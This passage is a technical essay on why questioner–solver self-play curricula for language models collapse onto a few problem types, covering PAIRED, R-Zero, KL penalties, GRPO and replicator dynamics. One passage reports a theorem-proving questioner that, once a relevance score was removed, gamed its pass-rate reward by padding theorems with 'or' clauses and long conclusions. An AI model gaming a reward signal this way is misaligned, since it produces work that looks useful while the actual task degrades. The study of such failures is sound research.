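An entropy bonus suits this task well because each target is a pair of coordinates, so more entropy in the questioner's output means a wider spread of targets. With a language model, this bonus could reward retelling the same problem with a different story. Even in these simple spaces, CuSP seemed to do better without the bonus in a walking task.

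*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why PAIRED often does worse than its theory predicts. In one maze environment, the questioner places up to 60 walls on a 13-by-13 grid and receives a reward only after the other agents have tried the finished maze, so it gets little information about which walls mattered. The other two agents are also learning, so the same maze can earn a different reward later. Mediratta and colleagues found that the questioner's entropy often collapsed before it had explored many designs. The mazes became sparser as training went on, and the solver did poorly on more complicated ones.

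Dennis and colleagues' mazes had grown more complex under the same kind of reward, so a regret reward doesn't always lead to collapse. Mediratta and colleagues used a later implementation whose default settings gave the questioner no entropy bonus. They tracked entropy, wall counts and path lengths, which show a loss of complexity but not how many kinds of maze remained.

In car racing, the questioner stalled for another reason. It draws a track by choosing 12 points, and early on it found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the solver could not. After five million training steps, the solver still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily. These tracks kept producing regret, so the questioner had no incentive to draw more complicated ones.

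### Random levels with selection

The main alternatives to PAIRED do not train a questioner. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates random environments, or levels, and scores each by the solver's approximate regret. It stores the highest-scoring levels and trains the solver on them again. ACCEL, a later method, also makes small random changes to stored levels. A baseline in *DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of machine-learning research tasks, still uses this approach. It scores a large batch of random levels, then trains on a mixture of the best ones and new random ones.

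Mediratta and colleagues compared such methods with two changes to PAIRED: an entropy bonus for all three agents, and copying, in which the solver also learns to imitate the antagonist. The maze columns give the average share of test mazes solved, and the racing column gives the average score on 20 tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits.

| Method | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, up to 60 walls | Car racing |
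|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% | 21% | 26 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% | 52% | 498 |
| PAIRED with copying | 18% | 49% | 129 |
| PAIRED with both | 59% | 47% | 386 |
| Random levels with selection | 64% (PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) | 531 (PLR) |

The entropy bonus helped in all three environments and made the generated levels more complex. But the bonus also went to the solver and the antagonist, so we can't credit all the gains to a wider range of levels. In the mazes with up to 60 walls, having the solver and the antagonist copy each other did about as well without the bonus. The best racing result, 641, came from combining the bonus with copying. That was well above PLR's score, so a trained questioner can beat random levels once it stops collapsing.

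Random generation avoids collapse because it draws each new batch from the full range of levels, regardless of which levels scored well before. Selection can still cause some narrowing. Florensa and colleagues tested SAGG-RIAC, an older method that divides the goal space into regions and samples from them without a trained generator. It sampled increasingly from areas it had already divided into many regions, which slowed exploration.

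Random generation also works only when many random points in the task space are usable tasks. In one of Florensa and colleagues' tests, only about 0.02% of the space was reachable at the maximum of six goal coordinates, and choosing goals uniformly at random worked badly. Random generation is far less suited to written mathematics, because random strings of words almost never form a math problem. The nearest equivalent to a random level generator is an untrained questioner, which is already biased toward some problems and, in R-Zero, helped the solver less than a trained one.

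### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

GANs are known for a similar failure, called mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of similar items in the data, such as the sevens in a collection of handwritten digits. A generator that has collapsed might produce convincing sevens and no other digit. While the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can get the best possible score by repeating whichever image the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

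But as generated sevens pile up, the discriminator learns to rate sevens as more likely to be fake, and the generator may switch to threes. When the discriminator adapts again, the generator switches to another digit, a pattern called mode hopping. The generator may produce every digit over a long run but only one or two at any given time.

One important similarity is that a questioner, like a generator, adjusts its output to an opponent that is also learning, so the output that earns it the most reward keeps changing. Sukhbaatar and colleagues make the same comparison, describing their questioner as a kind of generator that finds hard examples for the solver. Their swimming worm's stopping places shifted, which looks a little like mode hopping, although one direction remained dominant.

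Li, He and colleagues found that R-Zero's questioner repeated earlier questions more often as training went on. This suggests that it didn't keep moving to new problem families, though it could have been cycling among a few old ones.

The opponents also have different objectives. A discriminator is trained to reject the generator's output, and the generator gains whenever the discriminator accepts it. A solver is trained to answer the question, but R-Zero's questioner gets the highest reward when the solver's answers are evenly split, so the questioner's gain is not simply the solver's loss.

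The larger difference is that a GAN has real data to match. If the generator stops making threes, the discriminator still trains on real ones, so a convincing generated three can still earn a good score. Researchers can also compare the digit counts in the output with those in the data. R-Zero has no set of problems that its questions should resemble. If its questioner stops writing about tangent circles, the difficulty reward gives it no extra credit for starting again. Methods that correct a GAN by comparing its output with real data therefore won't work on R-Zero unless someone supplies a set of problems for comparison.

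Goal GAN falls between these cases. Its generator has data to match, but only goals from the solver's previous round of training. If a region drops out of that round, the generator has no examples there to imitate. The store of earlier goals can bring the region back if the generator reached it at least once.

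## Why maximising reward concentrates the questions

R-Zero's questioner has no set of problems to match, so its reward determines which questions become more common. A simple model of this process ignores wording and treats the questioner as a set of probabilities over problem families. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of questions that come from family *i*, and let *r*ᵢ be their average reward. For now, the solver is fixed, so each *r*ᵢ is constant. This is accurate for part of every R-Zero round, because the solver's weights stay frozen during the questioner's five updates.

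expected reward = Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

The expected reward is linear in each family's share of the questions. Suppose there are ten equally common families, and one earns a reward of 0.50 while the other nine earn 0.45. Moving 1% of the questions into the best family raises the expected reward by 0.0005, whether that family already has 10% of the questions or 90%. Because this gain never shrinks, the questioner maximises its expected reward by writing questions from that family alone. Doing so raises the expected reward only from 0.455 to 0.500, but reduces the effective number of families from ten to one.

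The sum is linear because R-Zero scores each question separately. A solver probably learns less from its fiftieth "multiply, then add" problem than from its first, so a reward for what it learns from the whole set would increase less for the fiftieth. But the difficulty reward is the same for both if they split the frozen solver's answers evenly. Mishra (2026) gives a similar account of R-Zero in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*: without some pressure to cover more of mathematics, the questioner converges on a few familiar problem types that reliably earn a high reward.

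### How the shares change during training

Training moves toward this maximum gradually. In the simplest version, each family has a score *z*ᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. Increasing *z*ᵢ raises family *i*'s share at a rate of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) and lowers every other family *j*'s share at a rate of *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. Multiplying each rate of change by its family's reward and adding the results gives *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the current mean reward.

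A variant called the natural gradient measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, not by how far the scores move. This cancels the factor *p*ᵢ in the score update, and the shares then change according to the replicator equation:

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − r̄)

Evolutionary game theorists use this equation to model populations in which types that do better than average become more common. The ratio between two families' shares grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between their rewards. In the example, the best family's share after time *t* is 1 / (1 + 9 exp(−0.05*t*)). It starts at 10%, reaches 50% at about *t* = 44 and 90% at about *t* = 88, in units that depend on the step size. If the gap were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the share would still approach 100%, but it would take ten times as long.

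The ordinary gradient keeps the factor *p*ᵢ in the score update, which gives common families a further advantage. Suppose family A has 40% of the questions and earns an average reward of 0.48, family B has 2% and earns 0.50, and the remaining families earn 0.45. The mean reward across all questions is 0.463. Under the replicator equation, B's share rises relative to A's because B earns more. Under the ordinary gradient, A's score rises at a rate of 0.40 × 0.017 = 0.0068 and B's at 0.02 × 0.037 = 0.0007, so A's share rises relative to B's even though B earns more.

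*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that every option below the highest reward still vanishes in the end. B would therefore overtake A eventually, but a short training run could stop long before that.

When training relies on samples, the extra factor arises because a family affects the update only when the questioner writes a question from it, and A supplies twenty times as many questions as B. Giving B's rare questions more weight would correct for this, but Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that the ordinary update cancels the correction.

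*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows the problem in a coin-matching game. The learner wins a round by matching its opponent, which plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. A learner trained with the ordinary gradient was slow to switch because it had already made tails improbable. Its results were much worse when the game included a third choice that always lost. A learner trained without the probability factor adapted quickly in both versions.

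A language model does not store one score per family, so neither equation describes R-Zero exactly. But GRPO can produce this kind of reweighting in a real language model. Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B Instruct on transcripts of two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. At first the model answered as each character about half the time. After GRPO training on questions labelled A, it answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The researchers had deliberately trained the model to mix two behaviours, so reweighting was easier than it would be among families that arose without such training.

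The reweighting in R-Zero could have been modest in every round. In the sample that Li, Huang and colleagues drew from round five, the three largest families held 59.5% of the questions, or odds of about 1.5 to 1. If those families had held, say, 10% in round one, multiplying their odds by about 1.9 in each of the next four rounds would have been enough to reach that share.

### What the KL penalty changes

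The KL penalty makes the objective curved, so its maximum can be a mixture of families. Let *q*ᵢ be family *i*'s share under the reference model, and let β be the weight of the penalty:

objective = Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − β Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one family to another cannot help. This requires *r*ᵢ − β ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) to be the same for every family, which gives

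*p*ᵢ ∝ *q*ᵢ exp(*r*ᵢ/β)

The effect of the reward gap depends on its size relative to β. In the example, all ten families have a reference share of 10%. With β = 0.01, the gap of 0.05 is five times β, so the best family becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as common as each of the others. Its share is 148 / (148 + 9), or about 94%, and the effective number of families is 1.4. With β = 0.1, the gap is half of β, so the best family is e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, times as common as each of the others. Its share is about 15%, and the effective number is 9.9.

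R-Zero uses the smaller weight, as does *J-Zero* (2026), which takes most of its settings from R-Zero. The 94% is where training would lead if it continued, but each round has five updates, which may leave the questioner well short of the optimum.

The choice of reference also affects how much the questions concentrate. The reference in Huang and colleagues' formula is the previous questioner, so the penalty doesn't count changes from earlier rounds, and one that looks strong in a single round can still allow a good deal of concentration over several. Suppose the rewards stay the same and the questioner reaches its optimum in every round. With β = 0.1, the best family becomes 1.65 times as common relative to each of the others every round. After five rounds its share is 58%, the same as with a fixed reference and β = 0.02.

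*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every option keeps some probability. No family reaches zero, but with β = 0.01, each of the nine lesser families keeps only about 0.6% of the questions. In 1,000 training questions, a solver would see about six from each of those families and 943 from the best one.

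### Is the KL penalty "mode-seeking"?

Researchers often explain a loss of variety by calling the KL penalty mode-seeking, a term that comes from fitting one distribution to another. KL divergence is not symmetric, so its value depends on which distribution it averages over. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs. It is large when the model often produces things that are rare in the target, but it can stay fairly small when the model leaves out part of the target. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so leaving out part of the target makes it large. If the target has two separate peaks and the model can form only one, minimising reverse KL puts the model on one of the peaks, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both, including the gap between them.

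Maximising reward with the usual KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the questioner to the optimum derived above. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that minimising reverse KL reduces variety even when the target is varied. They study models that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their target removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the original model's proportions. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the collapse to reverse KL and adds a training term that approximates forward KL.

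GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the collapse to the target distribution. A model flexible enough to match the target will do so under either direction of the KL divergence, because both are zero only when the two distributions agree. If 94% of the target is one family of problems, a model that matches it perfectly will draw 94% of its questions from that family. On this view, collapse depends on how sharp the target is. The rewards, the reference model and β determine that sharpness. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely at the start.

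They also examine what happens if the penalty itself uses forward KL, measured from the reference model to the trained one. The optimum is then *p*ᵢ = β*q*ᵢ / (Λ − *r*ᵢ), where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the shares add up to 1. Applying both formulas to the ten families gives these shares for the best one:

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 17% |
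| 0.05 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.02 | 58% | 66% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 82% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 98% |

The weight of the penalty matters far more here than its direction, and the forward penalty gives the more concentrated result in three of the five rows. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's usual estimate may have produced a forward penalty where its designers intended a reverse one, so the forward column may be the relevant one for some GRPO systems.

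The direction of the KL divergence can still matter when a model does not match its target. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on a range of objectives between forward and reverse KL, all with the same target. The versions closest to forward KL proved the most theorems with 256 attempts at each, while those closest to reverse KL had the best success rate on a single attempt. Perfect training would have produced the same model under every objective, so the difference comes from how the trained models fall short of the target.

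Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides assume different kinds of reward. When every correct answer earns exactly 1, the target distribution can include many of them, so something else must explain why the trained model drops some. A difficulty reward is graded, so problem families rarely earn equal rewards, and a small β makes the target narrow. The narrow target is therefore the better explanation for a questioner, though the direction of the KL term could add to the loss of diversity among families with nearly equal rewards.

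### How GRPO enlarges small differences

GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a small difference in reward can count as much as a large one. Suppose a group has two questions from one family, each with a reward of 0.30, and two from another, each with a reward of 0.50. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is about 0.115, so the advantages are −0.87 for the lower pair and 0.87 for the higher. If the lower rewards were 0.48 instead, the mean would be 0.49 and the standard deviation about 0.0115, so the advantages would still be −0.87 and 0.87, even though the gap between the families would be 0.02 rather than 0.2.

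Mishra's version of GRPO subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a reward gap one-tenth as large produces a policy gradient one-tenth as large.

The two pushes are exactly equal only when the gap between the families accounts for all the variation in the group. R-Zero's measurements are too coarse for that. Its solver answers each question ten times, so the difficulty reward for a single question moves in steps of 0.1, and a gap of 0.02 can appear only in a family's average. Each measurement is also noisy. If the solver is equally likely to give either of two answers, the measured reward averages about 0.38, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. With that much noise, a family that earns 0.02 more on average has an advantage about 0.2 higher on average, compared with 1.7 in the example without noise. Small gaps still have an effect, but the effect builds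 up over many questions.

Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty, because GRPO rescales the rewards but not the penalty. If the standard deviation is 0.1, every reward gap becomes ten times as large, which is roughly equivalent to dividing the KL weight β by ten. R-Zero's weight of 0.01 then acts like 0.001, and the best family's eventual share rises from 94% to nearly 100%. The conversion is approximate because the standard deviation differs from group to group, but it suggests that comparing a KL weight with the original rewards can greatly overstate the penalty's strength.

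### Tied families and neutral drift

When several families tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them has the same expected reward, so maximising reward does not favour an even mixture. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two tied families stays constant. The optimum with a KL penalty keeps them in the reference model's proportions, so, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, a rare family does not catch up with an equally rewarded common one, however small the penalty coefficient β is.

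Even when families of problems are tied on reward, sampling noise changes their shares. In any batch, one of the tied families will appear more often than its share, or its questions will happen to split the solver's ten answers more evenly. GRPO then makes that family more likely, and nothing restores the earlier shares. The next batch starts from the new shares, so the chance differences accumulate. Population geneticists call this process neutral drift, and it can spread one version of a gene through a whole population even though that version is no better than the others.

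Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyse drift of this kind in what they call the Diversity Decay Theorem. It concerns a model's solutions to a single prompt when each solution is either right or wrong, and it gives a different result for each of three training methods:

- STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, lets the most common correct solution take over even without noise.
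- GRPO gives all correct solutions the same score. Their proportions stay the same on average, but noise moves them until only a few solutions are common.
- DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes the correct solutions equally likely, though noise can upset this.

The size of the noise is proportional to 1/√*B*, where *B* is the batch size, so larger batches slow the drift.

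The analysis assumes a finite set of possible solutions, bounded rewards, and a model that can set the probability of each solution separately. It approximates many small updates as a continuous random process. The theorem applies when the objective rewards variety little or not at all, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar state that it does not cover every method that uses a single reward. They also assume that each solution keeps a small minimum probability, so "fixation" means that nearly all the probability gathers on a few solutions while the others remain possible.

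The GRPO case carries over to R-Zero fairly well. R-Zero's questioner gets the same prompt every time, and problem families with equal rewards correspond to the correct solutions. The theorem does not specify how fast the questions concentrate, though, and that depends heavily on how far each update moves the families' shares. Suppose ten families are tied and each update replaces their shares with those found in a batch of 64 questions. Two questions picked at random initially have a 90% chance of coming from different families. After 25 updates, the number R-Zero makes in five rounds, that chance falls to about 61% on average. If each update moves the shares only a tenth of the way toward those in the batch, the chance stays just under 90%. Over a run of this length, drift alone could therefore be a major cause of collapse or a negligible one.

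The ordinary gradient also pushes toward concentration, and does so more steadily. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when two options tie for the highest reward and less rewarding options are also present, the more common of the two keeps growing relative to the other. They left open whether the rarer one vanishes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable even when rewards are equal. Their equation does not support this if every outcome earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero and the outcomes' shares do not change.

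Experiments by Sinha and colleagues show that a policy can collapse onto one outcome even when others are equally good. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, the probability spread over all four regions.

Repeated runs from the same model should help distinguish drift from a real difference in reward. Under pure drift, the chance that a problem family tied on reward takes over equals its starting share, so the runs should often settle on different families. If some families earn more reward than the rest, the same ones should tend to take over each time.

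### A small test with an arithmetic game

A student project at Stanford tried a questioner simple enough to compare with these formulas. The solver, a language model with half a billion parameters, played Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 9 can reach 24 with 3 × 5 + 9. The questioner was a small network, not a language model. It chose among a few dozen settings, which specified how many numbers to give and how large the numbers and target should be. A program then generated a solvable problem to match.

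The questioner's reward was *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solver's pass rate on the problem, so it peaked at 0.25 when the solver succeeded half the time. The project added an entropy bonus with weight λ. An entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty toward equal shares, apart from a constant, so the earlier formula applies with λ in place of β. With λ = 0.01, a setting that earns 0.05 more than another should become about 148 times as common. With λ = 0.1, it should become only 1.65 times as common, and even the largest possible gap, 0.25, gives a ratio of 12.

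The results fit this pattern. With λ = 0.01, the questioner's entropy fell to zero and stayed there for the last third of training, as it kept choosing a single hard setting. With λ = 0.1 or 0.3, the questioner did not collapse.

The solver's accuracy on problems with three or four numbers also fell as it trained with the collapsed questioner, from 48.9% at step 25 to 40.5% at step 100. A solver whose problems came from randomly chosen settings reached 49.4%, and solvers trained with the stronger entropy bonuses reached 50.5% and 51.4%. When half of each batch also came from a curated set of problems, the best result was 58.3%, close to the 59.0% from training on the curated set alone. The test had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

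In this case, a difficulty reward with too weak a bonus for variety was enough to make the questioner collapse, even without several other possible causes. The questioner wrote no text, so it could not disguise a repeated problem with new wording. Every problem had a solution, and a program checked the answers, so flawed questions and wrong pseudo-labels did not cause the collapse.

The choice of a hard setting is less easy to explain, because the reward peaks at a pass rate of one half. A hard setting gives the highest reward only if the solver succeeds on it about half the time, and the project does not report the solver's pass rate on that setting. The questioner may have found the setting with the highest reward, or it may have narrowed too early and stayed with one that was no longer the best. The solver was training at the same time, so the rewards were not fixed as they are in the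 formula.

### What the model leaves out

A language model produces every problem family from the same weights, so an update that favours one sequence problem can also make other sequence problems more likely, including kinds that the questioner has not written before. The replicator equation omits this effect. In it, a family with a share of zero stays at zero, and one family grows only at the expense of the rest. The equation could therefore overstate how quickly a questioner narrows to a single family, even if a few related families do come to dominate.

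The model also assigns each family a single reward, whereas real questions vary within a family. A questioner might make a "multiply, then add" problem harder by choosing larger constants or asking for a later term. The family could then keep earning a high reward as the solver improves, so the assumption of fixed rewards may be more realistic than it first appears.

R-Zero's repetition penalty also makes the reward nonlinear, since a question earns less as its cluster grows. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives the penalty the same weight as a difficulty reward that peaks at 1. If the clusters matched families exactly, the best of the ten families would stop gaining share at about 19% of the questions, because its penalty would then cancel its advantage. R-Zero clusters questions by wording, which splits families across clusters, so its reward is closer to linear.

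Finally, the model does not explain why some families of questions get higher rewards than others. A test on a language model would record each family's average reward in one round and compare it with the family's growth by the next. If families with higher rewards did not grow faster than equally common families with lower rewards, the linear-reward argument would be a poor explanation of the collapse.

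## Why an improving solver does not restore variety

The solver changes in every round, so there is some reason to expect variety to return on its own. Once the solver masters a problem family, its answers to each of those problems agree, and the questioner stops getting a difficulty reward for writing them. The questioner should then get more reward for writing something else.

The table gives the solver's agreement rate, with the difficulty reward in brackets, for three problem families: "multiply, then add" sequences, arrangements of letters, and tangent circles.

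| Stage | Sequences | Arrangements | Circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.8 (0.2) |
| After training on sequences | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.8 (0.2) |
| After training on arrangements | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.8 (0.2) |

Sequences earn the most reward at the start, so the questioner mostly writes those. Training on them raises the solver's agreement rate to 0.9, so arrangements then earn the most. Once the solver has mastered arrangements, circles earn the most. Over enough rounds, the solver would practise all three.

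The table probably exaggerates how fast a solver learns. R-Diverse is a version of R-Zero with added penalties for repetition. Li, He and colleagues, who developed it, tested its solvers on 200 questions from each round. On the round-one questions, the untrained model got 47.5% right, and the solver got 55.0% after one round of training and 60.5% after five. At that pace, a family could keep most of its reward for the whole run. But these are averages, so the solver may have mastered some families and made no progress on others.

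### Harder versions of the same problem

The difficulty reward applies to each question separately, so a questioner can recover it by writing harder questions in the same family. When the solver's agreement rate on sequence problems reaches 0.9, using larger constants or asking for a later term may bring it back to 0.5. The new sequence problems then earn a reward of 0.5, while arrangement problems still earn only 0.3.

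A questioner that has already narrowed is also more likely to generate a harder sequence problem than a problem about circles. GRPO compares questions within a group, and Li, He and colleagues used groups of four. If 90% of the questions are sequence problems, about 66% of the groups contain only sequence problems. In those groups, the update can favour harder sequence problems over easier ones, but there is no circle problem to favour.

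The change can be very small. Mishra gives several R-Zero questions that ask for the smallest *n* such that *x*ⁿ + *x*ⁿ⁻¹ + … + *x* + 1 is divisible by a given polynomial. The answer is 2 for *x*² + *x* + 1, 3 for *x*³ + *x*² + *x* + 1, and 7 for *x*⁴ + 1. A solver that had learned to answer with the divisor's highest exponent would get the first two right and the last one wrong.

Li, He and colleagues show five R-Zero questions, one per round, that each ask for the smallest number with some property. The later questions tend to have more conditions, which the researchers present as growing difficulty, but two of the five have no answer. The round-one question requires *n*² to have twice as many divisors as *n*, which is impossible because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The round-five question requires a remainder on division by 1 to be prime, but that remainder is always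 0, so more conditions don't always make an exercise harder.

The clearest example comes from theorem proving in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In Self-Guided Self-Play, Bailey and colleagues' system, the questioner receives a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. Another copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and cleanly stated the new theorem is. When the researchers removed the Guide's score, the questioner's reward depended only on the solver's pass rate, and the questioner began writing conclusions that joined several claims with "or". Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have such conclusions, but the share among generated theorems rose above 80%. The generated theorems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. More of the generated theorems had a pass rate suitable for training,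 yet the solver proved fewer of the target theorems.

Harder versions of a familiar problem can still be useful. In R-Quest, the revised loop that Li, Huang and colleagues propose, a question earns no difficulty reward if a model flags it as a repeat of any of eight others from its batch. Raising the number of comparisons to 16 cut the share of the five largest families in round four from 30.0% to 16.8%, but the solver did worse throughout. The researchers suggest that the stricter check removed challenging variants that the solver could have learned from, though they did not test those variants separately.

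*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* measured problem difficulty in Absolute Zero. The researchers sampled 800 predict-the-output problems from different stages of training, and had the trained 7-billion-parameter model and its untrained version answer each one eight times. The later problems were harder, with lower pass rates and longer answers. But the model's entropy fell during training, meaning its output became more predictable. Rewarding the questioner most for problems with a 50% pass rate had little effect on entropy and reduced final validation accuracy by 2%.

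### Returning to old families

Suppose the questioner moves from sequences to arrangements. While the solver practises arrangements, it may partly forget sequences, and its agreement rate on them may slip from 0.9 to 0.7. Sequences then earn 0.3 again, more than the 0.2 for circles, so the questioner goes back to them. During that round, the solver's agreement rate on arrangements slips to 0.7, and they become the best choice again. The questioner can alternate like this indefinitely, following the rewards correctly at every step, and never choose circles because they never earn the most.

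Li, He and colleagues call this pattern "cross-iteration mode cycling" and attribute it to R-Zero's repetition penalty, which has no record of earlier rounds. They found that R-Zero's questions increasingly duplicated earlier ones, but this is indirect evidence of cycling because it would also happen if the questioner kept to the same few families throughout. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing each family's share of the questions in every round.

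The evidence of forgetting is also incomplete. In R-Diverse, 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds. Without these questions, the solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 52.59 to 51.18, which Li, He and colleagues take as a sign of more forgetting. The benchmarks cannot show which problem families, if any, the solver forgot. With the earlier questions included, the solver's scores on questions from earlier rounds never dropped by more than 1.5 points from one round to the next, which is well within the noise for 200 questions.

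R-Zero does not replay old questions. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) reproduced R-Zero and tested each round's solver on each round's questions. If solvers kept what they had learned, later ones should have done better on a given set, but they did not do so consistently. Either forgetting or a general decline in the solver could explain this. Difficulty also fluctuated, with the fourth questioner's problems easier for every solver than the third's, and the fifth's harder again. Cycling between problem families might produce this pattern, but so could a questioner that stayed within one family.

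### Starting from the previous questioner

R-Zero's questioner begins each round with the weights it had at the end of the last one, so it starts with the same mix of problems even when the rewards change. Suppose that by the time the solver has mastered sequences, the questioner writes 90% sequences, 8% arrangements and 2% circles. If each round doubled the odds of the other two types relative to sequences, arrangements would need more than three rounds to match sequences and circles would need more than five, but many R-Zero experiments last only five rounds.

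Mishra's system, Prism, instead starts each new questioner as a copy of the latest solver. Mishra chose the solver because it may have become better at mathematics than a questioner descended from earlier ones, and because it has not been through the repeated updates that narrowed the questioner's output. Mishra overstates the case in calling the solver an unbiased starting point, since it has trained on the narrow set of questions, and changes in how it answers could also affect the questions it writes.

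Prism also adds a reward for questions from rarely visited topics. Mishra tested the two changes separately and together on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Topic reward | Continue from last questioner | Restart from solver |
|---|---|---|
| Without | 79.60 | 79.12 |
| With | 80.46 | 81.02 |

The restart lowered the score by 0.48 points without the topic reward and raised it by 0.56 points with the reward. Mishra reasons that a solver has no training in writing good questions, so a fresh start helps only if the reward also encourages variety. This explanation is plausible, but each difference amounts to about three problems out of 500, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a single score near 80% on a test of this size.

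These scores also measure the solver's accuracy, not the variety of the questions. Mishra sorted questions into 128 topic clusters and found that the untrained model's questions covered 89 of them, compared with 65 for R-Zero and 107 for Prism. Prism combines the restart with the topic reward, and its difficulty reward peaks at 0.75 instead of 0.5. There are no cluster counts for the restart alone, so its effect on variety is unknown.

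Never training the questioner would also prevent it from carrying a narrowed distribution forward. Bailey and colleagues tried this in their theorem-proving system. As the solver improved, fewer of the frozen questioner's problems were hard enough to train on. The solver did better than one trained without any generated problems, but worse than one whose questioner trained without the Guide, even though that questioner degenerated.

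### When the solver's answers stop varying

The questioner can also lose its reward. If the solver gives the same answer on nearly every attempt, its agreement rates on sequences, arrangements and circles all approach 1.0, and all three rewards approach 0. Where a checker is available, the solver's pass rate on each problem approaches either 1 or 0, and both earn nothing. The questioner then has no differences in reward to learn from, so it has no incentive to broaden its output.

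Just before that point, GRPO could speed up the narrowing because it enlarges small differences in reward. Suppose the agreement rates are 1.0 for sequences, 1.0 for arrangements and 0.9 for circles. Circles earn only 0.1, but the other two families earn nothing, so the questioner could quickly concentrate on circles, the last family on which the solver's answers still disagree.

Bailey and colleagues saw the signal disappear when they compared two ways of training their solver:

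- CISPO, like GRPO, scores each proof attempt against the others for the same theorem. It differs mainly in how it limits the size of each update.
- REINFORCE½ only makes correct proofs more likely, and it skips any theorem that the solver proves in more than half of its eight attempts.

If the solver proves a theorem in six of eight attempts, CISPO makes the six correct proofs more likely and the two failures less likely, which moves the solver toward eight out of eight. REINFORCE½ instead leaves the theorem out of training.

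With CISPO, the solver's entropy fell rapidly, its pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the questioner failed to learn. The solver was projected to eventually prove essentially the same share of theorems as one trained with CISPO and no questioner. With REINFORCE½, the solver's entropy stayed stable, its pass rates remained spread out, and the questioner's reward rose.

The questioner and the solver may influence each other. When the solver trained only on the target theorems, it also lost entropy with REINFORCE½, though more slowly than with CISPO. Bailey and colleagues therefore think that new problems from the questioner help keep the solver's answers varied, which gives the questioner more to learn from.

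The comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy, because the two methods also differ in how they treat failed proofs and in their learning rates. Adding an entropy bonus to CISPO would be a cleaner test. Bailey and colleagues suggest that such a bonus, or a KL penalty, could make methods like CISPO usable in self-play.

R-Zero's solver also produces less varied solutions over time, at least in long runs. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems at several points. The average number of distinct correct solution paths per problem fell from 2.64 in round four to 1.41 in round fifteen. Part of that fall reflects a drop in accuracy from 43.0% to 28.9%, but the entropy over all solution paths also fell by more than a third. Wang and colleagues do not give the solver's agreement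 rates on the generated questions, so it is unclear whether R-Zero's questioner ran short of reward. The audit by Li, Huang and colleagues found heavy concentration by round five, so the narrowing starts well before round fifteen.

### A target that moves with the solver

Fan and colleagues argue that the loop is unstable because the questioner's reward depends on a solver that keeps changing. They illustrate this with a model in which one number, φ, stands for the solver's ability and another, τ, for a question's difficulty:

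chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(τ − φ))

The chance is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal, and the questioner's reward peaks there.

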